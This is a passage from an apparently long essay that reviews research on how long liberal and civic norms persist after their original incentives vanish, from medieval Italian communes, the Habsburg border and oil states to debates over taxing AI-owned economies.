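How a town used its independence seems to have mattered more. Towns that joined the Lombard League, an alliance that defeated Emperor Frederick I in 1176, have about 2.5 more nonprofits per 1,000 people than towns that were never communes. The difference is 1.6 for communes that stayed neutral and 1.1 for those that sided with the emperor. Towns willing to fight may have been more cooperative to begin with, but people could also have learned from the victory that cooperation works.

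Guiso and colleagues favor the second explanation. They think communes strengthened people's belief in their ability to achieve things, and that parents and teachers passed this belief on. In a survey, 275,186 eighth-graders answered questions such as why a drawing had turned out well, with options including luck, help and effort. Pupils in former communes scored 13% of a standard deviation higher on a measure of crediting their own effort for success and blaming outside causes for failure.

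But that belief can account for only a small part of the legacy. In the same data, an increase of one standard deviation in the belief is associated with 0.3 more nonprofits per 1,000 people. An increase of 13% of a standard deviation is therefore associated with about 0.04 more, which is 2% of the difference in nonprofits between former communes and other towns. Even if the survey measured the belief badly and the true figure is several times higher, most of the difference has some other source.

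Civic habits can also serve illiberal ends, since people who are used to organizing can organize in support of a dictatorship. In *Bowling for Fascism* (2017), Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth found that the Nazi Party recruited members faster in German towns with more clubs and associations. Whatever habits the communes instilled also did not stop lords from taking over, and centuries passed before the communes' citizens could choose their rulers again.

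### Courts and police on either side of a vanished border

The Habsburg Empire ruled much of central and eastern Europe until 1918. Historians describe its officials as fairly honest and hard-working, and usually rate its administration above those of the neighboring Ottoman and Russian empires. Its old border now runs through Poland, Ukraine, Romania, Serbia and Montenegro. In each country, people on both sides of it have lived under the same national institutions for generations.

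Becker, Boeckh and colleagues, in *The empire is dead, long live the empire!*, used this border as a natural experiment. Using a 2006 household survey, they compared people in communities within 200 kilometers of each other on opposite sides. Those on the Habsburg side trusted courts and police more and were less likely to pay them bribes. In a separate survey, firms there also trusted the courts more.

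The differences disappeared when the researchers pretended that the border lay 100 kilometers to either side of its true position, which suggests that they don't just reflect a general rise in trust toward the west of Eastern Europe, regardless of the empire. The two sides were also alike in altitude, the size of their medieval towns and their access to medieval trade routes.

The surviving effect was limited to what people had learned about the local judge and police officer. Becker and Woessmann (2013), in *The Habsburg Empire and the long half-life of economic institutions*, report no significant difference in trust in presidents, parliaments or other people, or in membership of civic organizations. This makes it less likely that the Habsburgs had conquered unusually trusting regions, but it also means that decades or centuries of orderly administration left no general attachment to lawful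 government. As in Italy, longer exposure made little difference.

Families probably did not preserve this trust on their own, because wars and expulsions displaced so many of them. Becker and Woessmann suggest that schools, the quality of local officials and repeated dealings between officials and citizens also played a part. Citizens who expect clerks to be honest don't offer bribes, and clerks don't ask for them if they expect citizens to complain. New clerks and residents can learn this from the others, so the practice may survive even if the whole population gradually changes. It would be harder to preserve if a government replaced all the clerks at once.

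The empire's legacy varied by region. The Habsburgs settled the Military Frontier, a strip of land facing the Ottomans, with peasants who owed military service instead of the usual duties to a lord. This was an early case of a government granting freedoms because it needed soldiers. *History matters*, a study of the Croatian part, finds that the area is now poorer than the rest of Croatia and has higher unemployment. Its people trust public authorities more, but they also bribe them more often and trust one another less.

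### A lawful kingdom whose descendants cheated more

In the early seventeenth century, a newcomer named Shyaam founded the Kuba Kingdom, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, by uniting villages and small chieftaincies. By the standards of its time and region, the kingdom had many features of a modern state, including an unwritten constitution, separate political powers, taxes, a police force, and courts with juries and appeals. If lawful institutions teach people to follow rules, the descendants of the kingdom's subjects should be more law-abiding than their neighbors.

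Lowes, Nunn and colleagues (2017), in *The Evolution of Culture and Institutions*, found the opposite. Their clearest comparison is between the central Kuba and the Lele, who trace their descent to the same mythical ancestor, Woot, and speak related languages. Their ancestors migrated to the region together about two centuries before the Kuba kingdom existed. Shyaam built the kingdom east of the Kasai river, and the Lele, on the other side, remained outside it. Because the river determined who lived under Kuba law, earlier cultural differences are unlikely to explain later ones.

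Participants played two games for money. In the first, they could earn more by secretly breaking the rules. Nobody could tell whether any one person had cheated, but a group's combined results showed how much its members had cheated. In the second, they divided cash in private and could steal some of it. People of Kuba ancestry broke the rules more in the first game and stole more in the second.

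The result held among all 499 participants, among the 105 who were central Kuba or Lele, and among the 82 who were Lele or Bushong. The Bushong lived at the center of the kingdom and held a large share of its offices, so they had the most reason to regard its laws as legitimate. Resentment of a foreign ruler therefore does not easily explain the cheating. Lowes and colleagues also found no evidence that income, colonial investment or views of the former dictator Mobutu explained it.

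They explain the result with a model by the economist Guido Tabellini, in which parents care how their children behave, but teaching them to dislike cheating takes effort. Suppose that an untaught child would cheat at every opportunity, and that the state prevents 90% of cheating. Teaching the child honesty then changes what happens on only one occasion in ten, so parents gain a tenth as much from it as they would without a state. Many will not make the effort, and their children will behave well only while someone enforces the rules. Consistent with this, Kuba parents said it was less important to teach obedience and rule-following than other parents did, but they valued imagination and originality about as much.

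The three samples also suggest why other studies often find that good institutions and honest habits go together. The estimated harm was larger in the two narrower comparisons, where the groups began with the same culture. Lowes and colleagues infer that peoples with stronger norms of rule-following are more likely to build states. A researcher who compares states without allowing for this would attribute to institutions norms that existed before them. The Italian study is more prone to this error than the Habsburg one because towns formed their own communes, whereas an emperor imposed his officials.

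The samples are small, come from one kingdom, and reflect the combined effect of a whole package of institutions. Lowes and colleagues say the broader question of when laws crowd out good norms is still open. The Kuba results also don't contradict the Habsburg findings, because trusting a court is different from being honest when no court would find out. People could have great confidence in their institutions because they rely on them completely, which would leave them badly placed if those institutions failed.

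### Democratic capital

None of these old states was a democracy in the modern sense. In *Democratic Capital* (2009), the economists Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini studied democratic experience directly, using about 150 countries over 150 years. They treat it as a stock, like a country's machinery, that grows in years of democracy and depreciates in years of autocracy. A simple version is

*D*ₜ = (1 − δ)*D*ₜ₋₁ + δ*a*ₜ.

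Here *D*ₜ is the stock in year *t*, δ is the share that depreciates each year, and *a*ₜ is 1 if the country is a democracy that year and 0 otherwise. A country that has always been a democracy has a stock of 1, or 100%.

Persson and Tabellini found that democracies with more democratic capital were less likely to collapse, and that autocracies with more of it were more likely to become democracies. Democratic neighbors had the same two effects. They also describe a virtuous circle in which a lower risk of coups encourages investment and growth, which help consolidate democracy.

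How long the stock would protect a country depends on δ. The table gives the results of the formula for three possible values.

| Depreciation per year | Half-life under autocracy | Stock after 30 years of democracy | Stock after 150 years of democracy | What remains of that after 50 years of autocracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 26% | 78% | 47% |
| 2% | 34 years | 45% | 95% | 35% |
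| 5% | 14 years | 79% | 100% | 8% |

A low rate is reassuring only for old democracies. At 1% a year, a country that became a democracy 30 years ago has built up about a quarter of the maximum stock. At 5%, it has built up nearly 80% but would lose half of that within 14 years of a coup.

In this formula the stock declines only after democracy ends. If the labor incentive vanished but elections continued, the stock would keep growing, even if votes no longer had much influence on the government. Historical data cannot test this assumption about what sustains democracy, because rulers in nearly all long-lived democracies have needed their people's work and taxes throughout.

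Democracies may also seem to grow safer with age even if none of them does. Suppose that half of all new democracies have a 1% chance of collapse each year and the other half have a 10% chance. The average risk is 5.5% at first. After 20 years, 82% of the sturdy ones and 12% of the fragile ones are left, so the average risk among the survivors is about 2.2%, although no country's risk has changed. If the sturdy ones were sturdy because their economies needed skilled workers, their long experience would be a sign of the labor incentive, not a substitute for it. Researchers can adjust for income and other known differences between countries, but probably not for every difference.

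### Support that depends on results

Surveys can show whether living under democracy changes individuals. *(Successful) Democracies Breed Their Own Support* (Acemoglu, Ajzenman and colleagues, 2021) uses surveys from more than 110 countries to compare people of different ages within the same country. A Spaniard born in 1935, for example, lived under dictatorship until about age 40, while one born in 1975 has lived under democracy nearly all her life. Because countries became democratic at different times, the comparison can separate the effect of living under democracy from the effect of age.

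People who had lived under democracy for longer supported it more strongly. But almost all of this effect came from years under democracies that had performed well, with economic growth, peace and political stability, little corruption and good public services.

The support that democratic experience builds therefore depends more on how well elected governments perform than on how long democracy has lasted. If an automated economy made a country rich and its elected government shared the gains, citizens would have new reasons to support democracy even though nobody needed their work. This could help liberal norms survive after the labor incentive ends. If the government let most people become poor, each further year of democracy would add little support, and public attachment to democracy might weaken just as rulers lost their own reason to keep it.

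Von Knebel cites research finding that income per person rises by about 20% after a country democratizes, and notes that writers often credit this to democracies' emphasis on education. In an economy that did not need workers, educating them would no longer bring this gain, and an autocracy with the same machines might grow just as fast. In Besley and Persson's model, values and institutions strengthen or weaken each other, so losing democracy's economic advantage could start a decline in which each weakens the other.

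### From village councils to national governments

Some peoples chose local leaders by election or consensus long before they had a national government, while others passed the position from father to son. *The Transmission of Democracy* (Giuliano and Nunn, 2013) links anthropologists' records of these customs to countries' governments today. Countries whose people descend from societies with local democracy are more democratic now, and their citizens view democracy more favorably. These countries also tend to be richer and have better institutions.

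The comparison is between whole countries that differ in many ways, so it cannot show that village customs caused any of this. It does suggest that self-government can survive locally, where national rulers pay little attention. A king or colonial governor may not care how a village picks its headman, so the villagers can keep up the custom until they have a chance to apply it more widely.

*Power and Persistence* (Bentzen, Hariri and Robinson, 2019) also finds that indigenous democratic practices are associated with representative democracy today, but that the connection depends on how strong the indigenous groups were. A custom of choosing leaders survived among many peoples, but it affected national politics only where the group was strong enough to shape the national government that came later. Of the evidence on democratic tradition, this finding is the hardest to reconcile with the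 hope that norms alone could replace lost leverage.

### How often democracies break down now

Democracies already fail at a noticeable rate, even though their governments still need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. The V-Dem Institute scores countries on many aspects of democracy. Von Knebel cites a count based on V-Dem's data that found 42 countries becoming more autocratic in 2023. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2025* put the number at 45 for 2024, and counted 88 democracies and 91 autocracies.

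In *How democracies prevail* (2021), Boese, Edgell and colleagues studied whether democracies avoid a sustained decline and whether they survive one that has begun. Most democracies since 1900 have avoided such a decline, but of those that didn't, only about one in five survived. The study counted 36 breakdowns since 1993. Democracies were more resilient if courts could restrain the executive and if their institutions had been strong in the past, which fits the idea of democratic capital. Greater wealth made a decline less likely to begin but had no clear effect on whether a democracy survived one.

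If there were about 90 democracies at any time, those 36 breakdowns over about 27 years mean that about 1.5% of democracies broke down each year. At that rate, half would be gone after roughly 46 years. That estimate is too pessimistic for old, rich democracies, because many of the countries that broke down were poor or had only recently become democratic. It also leaves out recoveries.

Democratic breakdown is hard to stop once a decline is under way, but it has often been temporary. Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2025) found in *When autocratization is reversed* that about half of all declines since 1900 soon turned into renewed democratization, and that the share was nearly three quarters over the past three decades. Most of these reversals restored at least the earlier level of democracy. These results are compatible with the previous study's findings because a country can lose its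 democracy and regain it a few years later, and because the second study also includes declines that began in autocracies.

Whether democratic breakdowns would still be temporary under full automation depends on what has reversed them. In December 2024 the president of South Korea, a democracy only since 1987, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Legislators climbed fences to get in and voted to end martial law, crowds gathered outside, and many of the soldiers were reluctant to use force. The president gave way within hours. Belief in democracy brought people onto the streets, but the president's reliance on human soldiers also mattered.

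## How far persistence studies can be trusted

Democracies break down often enough for researchers to count the cases, but norms that fade over centuries are harder to observe. Most of the evidence on these norms therefore comes from comparing places, such as towns with and without a medieval massacre or counties with more and less slavery. Since 2019, economists have argued over whether these comparisons can support the conclusions researchers draw from them.

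### Why neighboring places mislead

In a hypothetical country with four provinces of 25 districts each, two provinces had mines in 1800, and two are liberal today for unrelated reasons. The liberal provinces could be any of six equally likely pairs. One pair is the two mining provinces, and another is the two without mines. So there is a one in three chance that old mines will perfectly predict today's attitudes in all 100 districts, although they had no effect. A researcher who treats the districts as 100 separate pieces of evidence, when there are really only four, will wrongly rule out coincidence.

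Nearby places resemble each other because they share soil, markets, churches and rulers, a problem called spatial correlation. Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, simulated 250 towns with two unrelated characteristics that varied across the map about as smoothly as real ones do. The variance of the towns' average across simulations was about 20 times what it would have been if the towns were independent, so the 250 towns provided about as much information as 12 independent ones.

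Economists usually judge a link by its t statistic, the size of the estimate divided by a measure of how much it would vary by chance. With independent observations, chance alone produces a t statistic above 2 about 5% of the time and above 4 almost never. In Conley and Kelly's simulations, unrelated characteristics produced a t statistic above 2 in 38% of cases and above 4 in 8%. Persistence studies often report t statistics of 4 or 5, which had seemed too large to be coincidences.

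Comparisons across an old border, like the Habsburg study's, have the same weakness. Kelly (2019), in an earlier paper also called *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, generated random but smoothly varying data for Peruvian towns on either side of a colonial boundary. Half the simulations showed a difference with a t statistic above 7.5. The Habsburg result is somewhat less open to this objection because the researchers also tested false borders, and a smooth regional pattern should have produced differences there too.

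### The dispute over published results

Kelly tested 27 studies from leading journals by replacing each one's historical variable with random noise that varied smoothly across the map, and then doing the same with the modern outcome. If noise often predicts the outcome as well as the real history does, the published link may be a coincidence. Only about a quarter of the results held up.

The links may also be weaker than the studies report. In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly applied three basic checks for regional trends to 25 studies and found that the effects typically shrank by more than half. Smaller effects imply shorter half-lives. If a study estimates that a fifth of a gap remains after 200 years but only a tenth does, the half-life is 60 years instead of 86.

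Hans-Joachim Voth, who co-wrote two of the studies that Kelly criticized, defended the field in *Persistence* (Voth 2020). He objected that Kelly had tested only the first and simplest analysis in each paper, without the controls added later. One of these papers linked Protestantism to literacy in nineteenth-century Prussia. By Voth's calculation, noise outperformed Protestantism 56% of the time in the simplest analysis, but only 1% of the time once the controls included location and district. Voth also complained that Kelly had picked one of five outcomes from the study of German antisemitism. For attacks on synagogues, noise did better only 2% of the time.

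Conley and Kelly's later paper partly answers this objection because it uses analyses with the full set of controls. When Conley and Kelly added simple controls for region or location, 10 of 30 published links lost statistical significance. They then used a stricter method that allows for complex regional patterns and groups the observations into a few large blocks, usually four, and only 2 of the 30 remained significant at the usual 5% level.

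The table shows their results for four studies discussed earlier and the Prussian study. Each figure is the chance of finding a link at least as strong as the one the study found if history had no effect.

| Link | As published | With simple regional controls | With the strict method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plough use and women's work | under 0.1% | 4.5% | 18% |
| Slavery and white southerners' politics | 1.3% | 1.3% | 20% |
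| Ancestral climate and respect for tradition | 1.1% | 28% | 7% |
| Medieval massacres and later antisemitism | 1.2% | 1.2% | 7% |
| Protestantism and literacy | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 12% |

A link that fails this test may still be real. With four blocks, a t statistic has to exceed 3.2 instead of about 2, so the method will miss many true effects. Conley and Kelly stress that they are showing only that the data often cannot settle the question, not disproving any study.

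Their 30 results also look stronger as a group than individually. If none of the links were real, about 7 or 8 should have had a figure below 25% by chance, but 19 did. Some of this excess must come from journals' preference for strong results, so it doesn't show how many links are real. Still, the excess makes it unlikely that Kelly's objection discredits the whole field, or that Voth is right to call most of the problem a myth.

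### The missing centuries

Even a solid link between 1350 and 1930 leaves almost six centuries unexplained. The economic historian Gareth Austin called this the "compression of history". *Persistence studies* (Cioni, Federico and Vasta, 2022) explains that he meant both skipping the changes between a cause and its supposed effect and treating places with different histories as if they had followed the same path.

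Peru shows the risk of skipping the years between a historical cause and its supposed effect today. Under the mita, the colonial government forced communities to send men to the silver mines, and a well-known study found that households in those areas are still poorer. But according to Cioni and colleagues, Leticia Arroyo Abad and Noel Maurer found that the mita's effect on population had faded away by the late seventeenth century, as people resisted it, partly by moving away. Something later may therefore explain today's poverty, although the mita could have affected incomes for longer than it affected population.

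Sometimes an old difference disappears and then returns. Ottoman armies burned and plundered Austrian towns on their way to Vienna in 1529 and 1683. Voth describes research showing that these towns were no more right-wing than others during the twentieth century. They moved toward the far-right Freedom Party only after it began campaigning against Turkish membership of the European Union in 2005. A researcher with data from only 1683 and 2010 would have wrongly inferred three centuries of continuous hostility. Any half-life calculated from those two dates would be misleading, because the hostility did not decline steadily.

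An old institution's effects can also outlast the institution. Suppose good colonial courts encouraged people to build schools, and the schools still raise incomes. A standard analysis would credit those incomes to the quality of courts today. Gregory Casey and Marc Klemp developed a correction for this error. Voth reports that it reduced the estimated effect of Protestantism in Prussia by only 9%, but a famous estimate of the effect of colonial institutions by 45%. Cioni and colleagues, citing a later version, put the reduction for colonial institutions at two thirds.

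Arroyo Abad and Maurer (2021), in *History Never Really Says Goodbye*, credit persistence research with many profound insights but argue that some of it has "overcorrected for past oversights", giving history too much weight after economists had long given it too little. *Persistence and Historical Evidence* reports econometric, analytical and historical errors that undermine two prominent studies that trace the rise of the Nazi Party to deep-rooted culture and social capital.

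These objections are most serious for studies that link a distant event to the present without examining the years in between. The study of slavery in the American South is less vulnerable to them because it follows voting through Reconstruction and compares counties that mechanized at different times. This evidence shows that new incentives sustained the old norm.

### Seven studies checked for a book

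The philosopher William MacAskill was considering citing seven persistence studies in *What We Owe the Future*, his book on how present actions affect the distant future. A researcher who posts online as Jsevillamol (2021) checked them for him. The resulting critical review, *Persistence*, covers two studies of the African slave trade and one each of the plough, German antisemitism, Indian ports, Italian communes and the medieval Church.

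The review examined whether each link was real, causal, and passed from parents to children. It found at least some evidence of a lasting link in all seven studies, but deliberately used the results that had best withstood criticism. On average, places that differed by one standard deviation in their history differed by about 0.28 standard deviations today. In the natural experiments, the average was only 0.11. The review calls both averages naive because the studies measure very different things.

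Only two studies met the review's standard for transmission through families. One found that Africans whose ancestors had suffered more from the slave trade trusted other people less, even when compared with others living in places with a similar history. The other found that immigrants' children in Europe held more individualistic attitudes if the medieval Western Church had been active for longer in their parents' home countries. According to the review, neither study can separate what parents teach from what they pass on genetically. The trust result also did badly in Conley and Kelly's strict test, where a link that strong would appear by chance 58% of the time.

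The review gave less support to cultural explanations for the findings of studies that bear more directly on liberal norms. It found Alesina and colleagues' evidence that families passed down gender roles weak. For the Italian communes, the most reliable link was with medals for resisting Fascism, and the review rejected the theory that people's belief in their own abilities had carried the communes' legacy forward. The legacies may still be real, but organizations, laws or property, rather than culture, may have preserved them.

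The review could not determine whether historical effects fade, or how fast. If norms decayed at similar rates, studies covering longer periods should find smaller effects, but the review found no such pattern. Seven studies are too few to show one reliably. Selection could also hide the pattern, because a study of a very old cause gets attention only if a large effect remains.

### Norms that lasted long enough to study

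Researchers rarely publish papers about norms that disappeared without a trace. Voth gives the example of witch-hunting. One might expect places that persecuted more women as witches to have less equal gender roles today, by the same reasoning that links medieval massacres to modern antisemitism. Voth knows of no paper that shows this and suspects that the link cannot be proven. Surveys of persistence research rarely count such failures.

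A hypothetical example shows how much this could distort an estimated half-life. Suppose 100 norms lost their economic purpose 200 years ago, each began with a 40-point gap between two regions, and a survey can reliably detect gaps of at least 6 points.

| Number of norms | True half-life | Gap left after 200 years | Does the survey detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 25 years | 0.2 points | No |
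| 30 | 50 years | 2.5 points | No |
| 10 | 200 years | 20 points | Yes |

Suppose 100 norms have an average half-life of 50 years, and most have a half-life of 25. Researchers would publish ten papers, all correct, and a reader would conclude that norms have a half-life of 200 years.

Selective publication can make norms seem to last longer than they do, even if they all fade at the same rate. Suppose they all have a half-life of 50 years, so that 2.5 points of each gap remain, and survey estimates typically miss the truth by 3 points in either direction. About one study in eight will report a gap of 6 points or more. If journals publish only those studies, every published half-life will be at least 73 years.

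Researchers can also try many combinations of causes and outcomes. With 20 historical events and 20 modern attitudes, there are 400 possible links, and about 20 will be significant at the 5% level by chance. Voth suggests that researchers register their hypotheses before looking at the data, as many development economists do. The review of seven studies adjusted for the number of outcomes in each paper, and several results became much weaker.

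### Lasting gaps and changing levels

The second limit would remain even if every published result were correct. Persistence studies measure differences between groups. Broadstreet's *The Persistence of Historical Persistence* describes a review by Alexandra Cirone and Tom Pepinsky that builds this into its definition, which covers only effects that "explain spatial variation". In simplified form, the studies estimate

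attitude today = *a* + *b* × history.

Here *b* is the difference that history makes between places, and *a* is the part that all places share. Even a perfect estimate of *b* would not show why or how fast *a* changes.

Suppose that over fifty years, support for equal rights falls from 90% to 50% in one country and from 70% to 30% in another. Both countries have lost roughly half of their support, but a persistence study would find no decline because the gap between them is still 20 points.

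Gender attitudes changed in this way in the twentieth century, though in a liberal direction. Voth writes that attitudes to women's work, premarital sex, homosexuality and corporal punishment have changed "beyond all recognition" in about 40 years. Women whose ancestors used ploughs can still be less likely than other women to have paid jobs, even though both groups are far more likely to have them than their grandmothers were.

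If other changes affect both groups equally, a lasting gap between them shows how much of the old incentive's influence remains. In the Chinese weaving counties, the gap suggests that centuries of well-paid work left parents more willing to have daughters than they would have been otherwise. But it cannot show how willing they would be if something changed attitudes throughout the country.

Full automation would probably be a change of that kind, because it would weaken the labor incentive in nearly every country and so mainly affect *a*. Denmark might remain more liberal than Russia for centuries, as a persistence study would predict, while both became much less liberal than they are now.

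### Which conclusions hold up

The claim that a norm can outlast its original incentive by several generations holds despite both limits. One sound case is enough to establish it, even if many other norms disappeared, and that case need only show a difference that the incentive caused. Some of the better evidence comes from studies of immigrants' children, which compare people with different backgrounds living in the same place. This makes spatial correlation less of a problem but doesn't remove it, because the parents' home countries tend to resemble their neighbors.

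Estimates of how fast attitudes fade are more trustworthy when researchers choose a population first and then follow how its attitudes change. The study of 24 attitudes among immigrants' descendants and the surveys of East Germans both did this. They included attitudes that faded quickly, and the half-lives calculated from them ran from about 8 to 91 years. The estimates of 130 years for tolerance in Indian ports and 175 years for antisemitism in German towns come from cases that researchers could study only because some of the attitude had survived. These estimates are better treated as examples of how long unusually durable norms can last than as forecasts for a typical norm.

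The finding that racial hierarchy weakened more where tractors arrived early is also less vulnerable to selection, because it compares what happened to one norm in different counties. The result could still be an artifact of spatial correlation if the counties that mechanized early were close together.

These half-lives describe how quickly gaps close, so they don't set a minimum level for liberal norms. A gap could have a half-life of 90 years even if support for equal rights collapsed everywhere within 20 years, or rose everywhere. Evidence about levels has to come from following whole countries over time, including countries whose rulers stopped depending on their people.

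## What happened when governments stopped needing their citizens

Some governments have already lost a major reason to need ordinary people. Oil exporters found revenue that required little work from their citizens, and many rich countries gave up mass armies. What happened to political rights in these countries is only partial evidence of what full automation would do, because no government has lost all its reasons at once.

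### Living on oil

The best-known account of rentier states, *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (Beblawi, 1987), stresses that their income from abroad is rent, a return on owning something such as an oil field rather than on working. Only a few people help to produce it, and the government collects most of it. The Arab oil states fitted this description in the 1980s, when oil brought in more than 90% of their governments' revenue but employed no more than 2% to 3% of their workers.

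Beblawi argued that citizens of rentier states, who pay virtually no taxes, demand much less say in politics. The argument about AI is more that rulers would have less reason to give citizens a say. The difference matters because contented citizens might still get their way if they became angry, but anger would not help citizens who had no power.

Gulf rulers provided for their citizens even though they had little need for them. In the early 1950s the ruler of Kuwait, Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim, began sharing out oil money by buying land from prominent families at prices that were largely unrelated to its market value. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates later did the same. Gulf governments also provided free or very cheap schools, health care and other services, and most citizens who wanted a government job could get one. But Beblawi describes much of this as the ruler's benevolence, which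 is easier to withdraw than something citizens have a right to.

Foreigners in the Gulf needed a citizen to sponsor them before they could practice many trades, and the sponsor took a share of what they earned. Foreigners who did useful work had a weaker legal position than citizens who did little, because legal standing depended much more on citizenship than on the value of a person's labor.

The Gulf monarchies had no long democratic tradition to lose, so they are better evidence of what rulers give people they don't need than of how fast liberal norms weaken. The link between autocracy and external revenue seems to be much older than oil. Archaeologists usually call revenue external if rulers can collect it without most people's cooperation, for example from mines, trade routes or plunder. *The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time* (2026) compares 40 cases from 31 past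 societies, using archaeology and written records. External revenue was among the features most strongly associated with autocracy, while population size mattered little. This correlation cannot show whether such revenue made rulers autocratic or whether autocrats were better at seizing it.

### The dispute over oil and democracy

Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, reviewed research on modern countries and found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, had disagreed, arguing that comparing oil states with other countries is misleading because the two groups also differ in unmeasured ways. They instead used data going back to 1800 to check whether each country became less democratic as its resource income rose. Only 8 of 53 resource-reliant countries seemed to fit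 that pattern, while 19 showed the opposite and 26 showed no clear pattern.

Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalyzed the same data in *The Big Oil Change*. They point out that oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but that countries without oil moved much further in that direction. Comparing an oil state only with its own past does not reveal this difference.

Andersen and Ross also argue that oil's effect depends on who gets the money. Until the late 1960s, a few large international companies kept most of the profit from oil in non-Western countries. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept worse terms, and the seizures peaked between 1973 and 1976. They cite an estimate that governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

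Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil income became democratic at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, those without it became democratic more than twice as often. Andersen and Ross found a fivefold difference when they counted only larger producers as oil states.

The average effect on a country's level of democracy was modest. When Andersen and Ross took 1980 as the turning point, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's score by about 1 point out of 100 over five years. When they used 1984 instead, the drop was 4.7 points. The estimate is imprecise because it depends so much on the choice of year, and Andersen and Ross acknowledge that they cannot prove nationalization caused the change. Still, the timing fits the rentier theory, which is about governments that receive oil money, better than the idea that oil in the ground is harmful.

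Most of this evidence concerns autocracies that failed to become democratic. An autocrat can use oil money to stay in power without anyone abandoning a liberal norm. The argument about AI mainly concerns existing democracies, and oil seems to have affected democracies differently.

### Windfalls in democracies

Caselli and Tesei (2016), in *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability*, studied democracies and autocracies separately, using data on 131 countries from 1962 to 2009. They tracked the world price of each country's main export, such as oil, coffee or copper. Few countries can influence that price much, so a rise is usually a windfall that domestic politics did not cause. They scored political systems from −10 for extreme autocracy to +10 for full democracy.

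Rising prices had no clear effect on democracies but made autocracies more autocratic, especially the milder ones. For example, the price of oil doubled in the three years before 2002, when Kazakhstan's president made it harder for political parties to keep their legal status. The number of legal parties fell from 19 to 8 within a year.

Caselli and Tesei calculate that a 10% price rise eventually lowers the score of a mild autocracy (−2) by 1.65 points and that of a harsher one (−6) by 0.8 points. For these figures, they seem to assume that the price keeps rising by 10% every year. The same estimates imply that the milder autocracy's score falls by only about 0.1 points in the first year.

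The study's model is less reassuring about democracies than its results are. In the model, the incumbent can spend money to stay in power by buying votes or repressing opponents. If the government gets little income from resources, power isn't worth that expense, and the incumbent allows fair competition. Once resource income passes some threshold, power is worth the expense, and the country becomes an autocracy. A democracy would therefore survive a small windfall but not one large enough to pass the threshold. The government of a fully automated economy could receive far more income than a few good years of coffee or oil sales would bring.

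Norway has had a very large oil windfall and has remained a stable democracy whether oil prices were high or low. All its men and women could vote by 1913, more than half a century before it found large oil deposits in 1969. Caselli and Tesei suggest that a country's threshold may be higher if its citizens are less deferential to those in power, or if holding office brings fewer personal rewards. Long experience of democracy could contribute to both, so that a leader would need more money to establish an autocracy.

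However, Norway never became a rentier state in Beblawi's sense. Most Norwegians work outside the oil industry, and the government still taxes their wages and spending. Oil gave the government extra money, but it still needed its citizens. Norway was also already prosperous and had democratic neighbors, so something other than its earlier democracy may have protected it. Venezuela held competitive elections for four decades from 1958 but later became an autocracy. Caselli and Tesei describe Venezuela's swings between democracy and autocracy as closely following the price of oil.

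### Taxing privately owned AI

Goldstein and Salib argue that an automated economy would not resemble an oil state. They reject Kulveit and colleagues' prediction that governments funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to represent their citizens. They point out that Beblawi's theory of rentier economies is about income from abroad, and that he wrote that even a substantial domestic rent does not create one. If citizens owned the AI, the government would have to tax them, and they could refuse to pay or threaten to halt production, much as workers can strike.

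Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that who owned the AI would matter a great deal. They expect redistribution to spread ownership more widely, which would make the government depend on many citizens for its revenue. They also argue that concentrated ownership might do little harm in a democracy, because elected leaders could win votes by seizing a dominant company's wealth and redistributing it.

The history of oil gives their argument some support, since oil had no clear effect on democracy while private companies kept most of the profits. But those companies were mostly foreign, so the period does not show how a government behaves when it depends on owners among its own citizens. Ownership also did not protect the companies for long, as some of the largest firms in the world lost their oil fields within a few years.

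The best answer to Goldstein and Salib starts from Beblawi's reason for treating foreign income as special. He reasoned that a country can sustain a domestic rent only if it has a vigorous productive sector, and therefore a class of people who produce things, whereas income from abroad can support a country without such a class. Full automation could also support a country without one, because machines would make up the productive sector. An automated economy could therefore be entirely domestic and still need about as little from the population as an oil field does.

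Owners would also find it harder to strike than workers do. Nobody can use a worker's skill without the worker, but a share in a data center is just a register entry that has value because courts enforce it. If shareholders refused to pay their taxes, a government with a few loyal engineers could cancel their shares and keep the machines running. The seizure that Goldstein and Salib see as a way to protect voters would then leave the government in direct control of its source of income, as in the Gulf.

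Their objection is stronger if ownership means physical control. In one of their scenarios, many cheap AI models can do most of the valuable work. If millions of people ran such models on their own machines, a government would struggle to seize them all and might have to bargain with their owners. Someone who owned only shares, or nothing, would have no such leverage and would depend on the vote for protection.

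### Armies without conscripts

One reason governments extended the vote was that they needed mass armies, which most rich democracies no longer need. The link was unusually direct in the United States, which lowered the voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, partly because it was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam. It ended the draft two years later, but 18-year-olds can still vote more than fifty years later. Britain, France and Germany also stopped conscripting young men, and none of them took away those men's right to vote.

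Suppose 20 democracies ended conscription and all kept universal suffrage for the next 30 years. If each had faced a 0.5% chance of losing it every year, the chance that all 20 would keep it would have been only about 5%. A 0.5% annual risk corresponds to a half-life of about 140 years, so the half-life of suffrage in these countries would probably be longer than that.

Young people kept the vote after governments ended conscription, but this only suggests how long a norm might last after losing one support while others remain. These governments still needed young people to work and pay taxes, and their smaller armies still consisted of people who could refuse an order. They might also need conscripts again. Sweden ended peacetime conscription in 2010 and decided in 2017 to bring it back. Politicians who tried to take the vote from young people would also have offended those voters and their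 parents for little gain.

### People who do not work

Pensioners resemble people after full automation because most of them do no paid work. In rich democracies, they have the same legal standing as workers and receive a large share of government spending. People whose disabilities prevent them from working also have rights that do not depend on earning a wage.

Political standing used to depend more on supporting oneself. Until 1918, British men who received poor relief could lose the right to vote. Parliament ended this rule in the same act that gave the vote to nearly all men and to many women over 30. The right to vote therefore came to depend less on work at a time when the government needed workers and soldiers more than ever.

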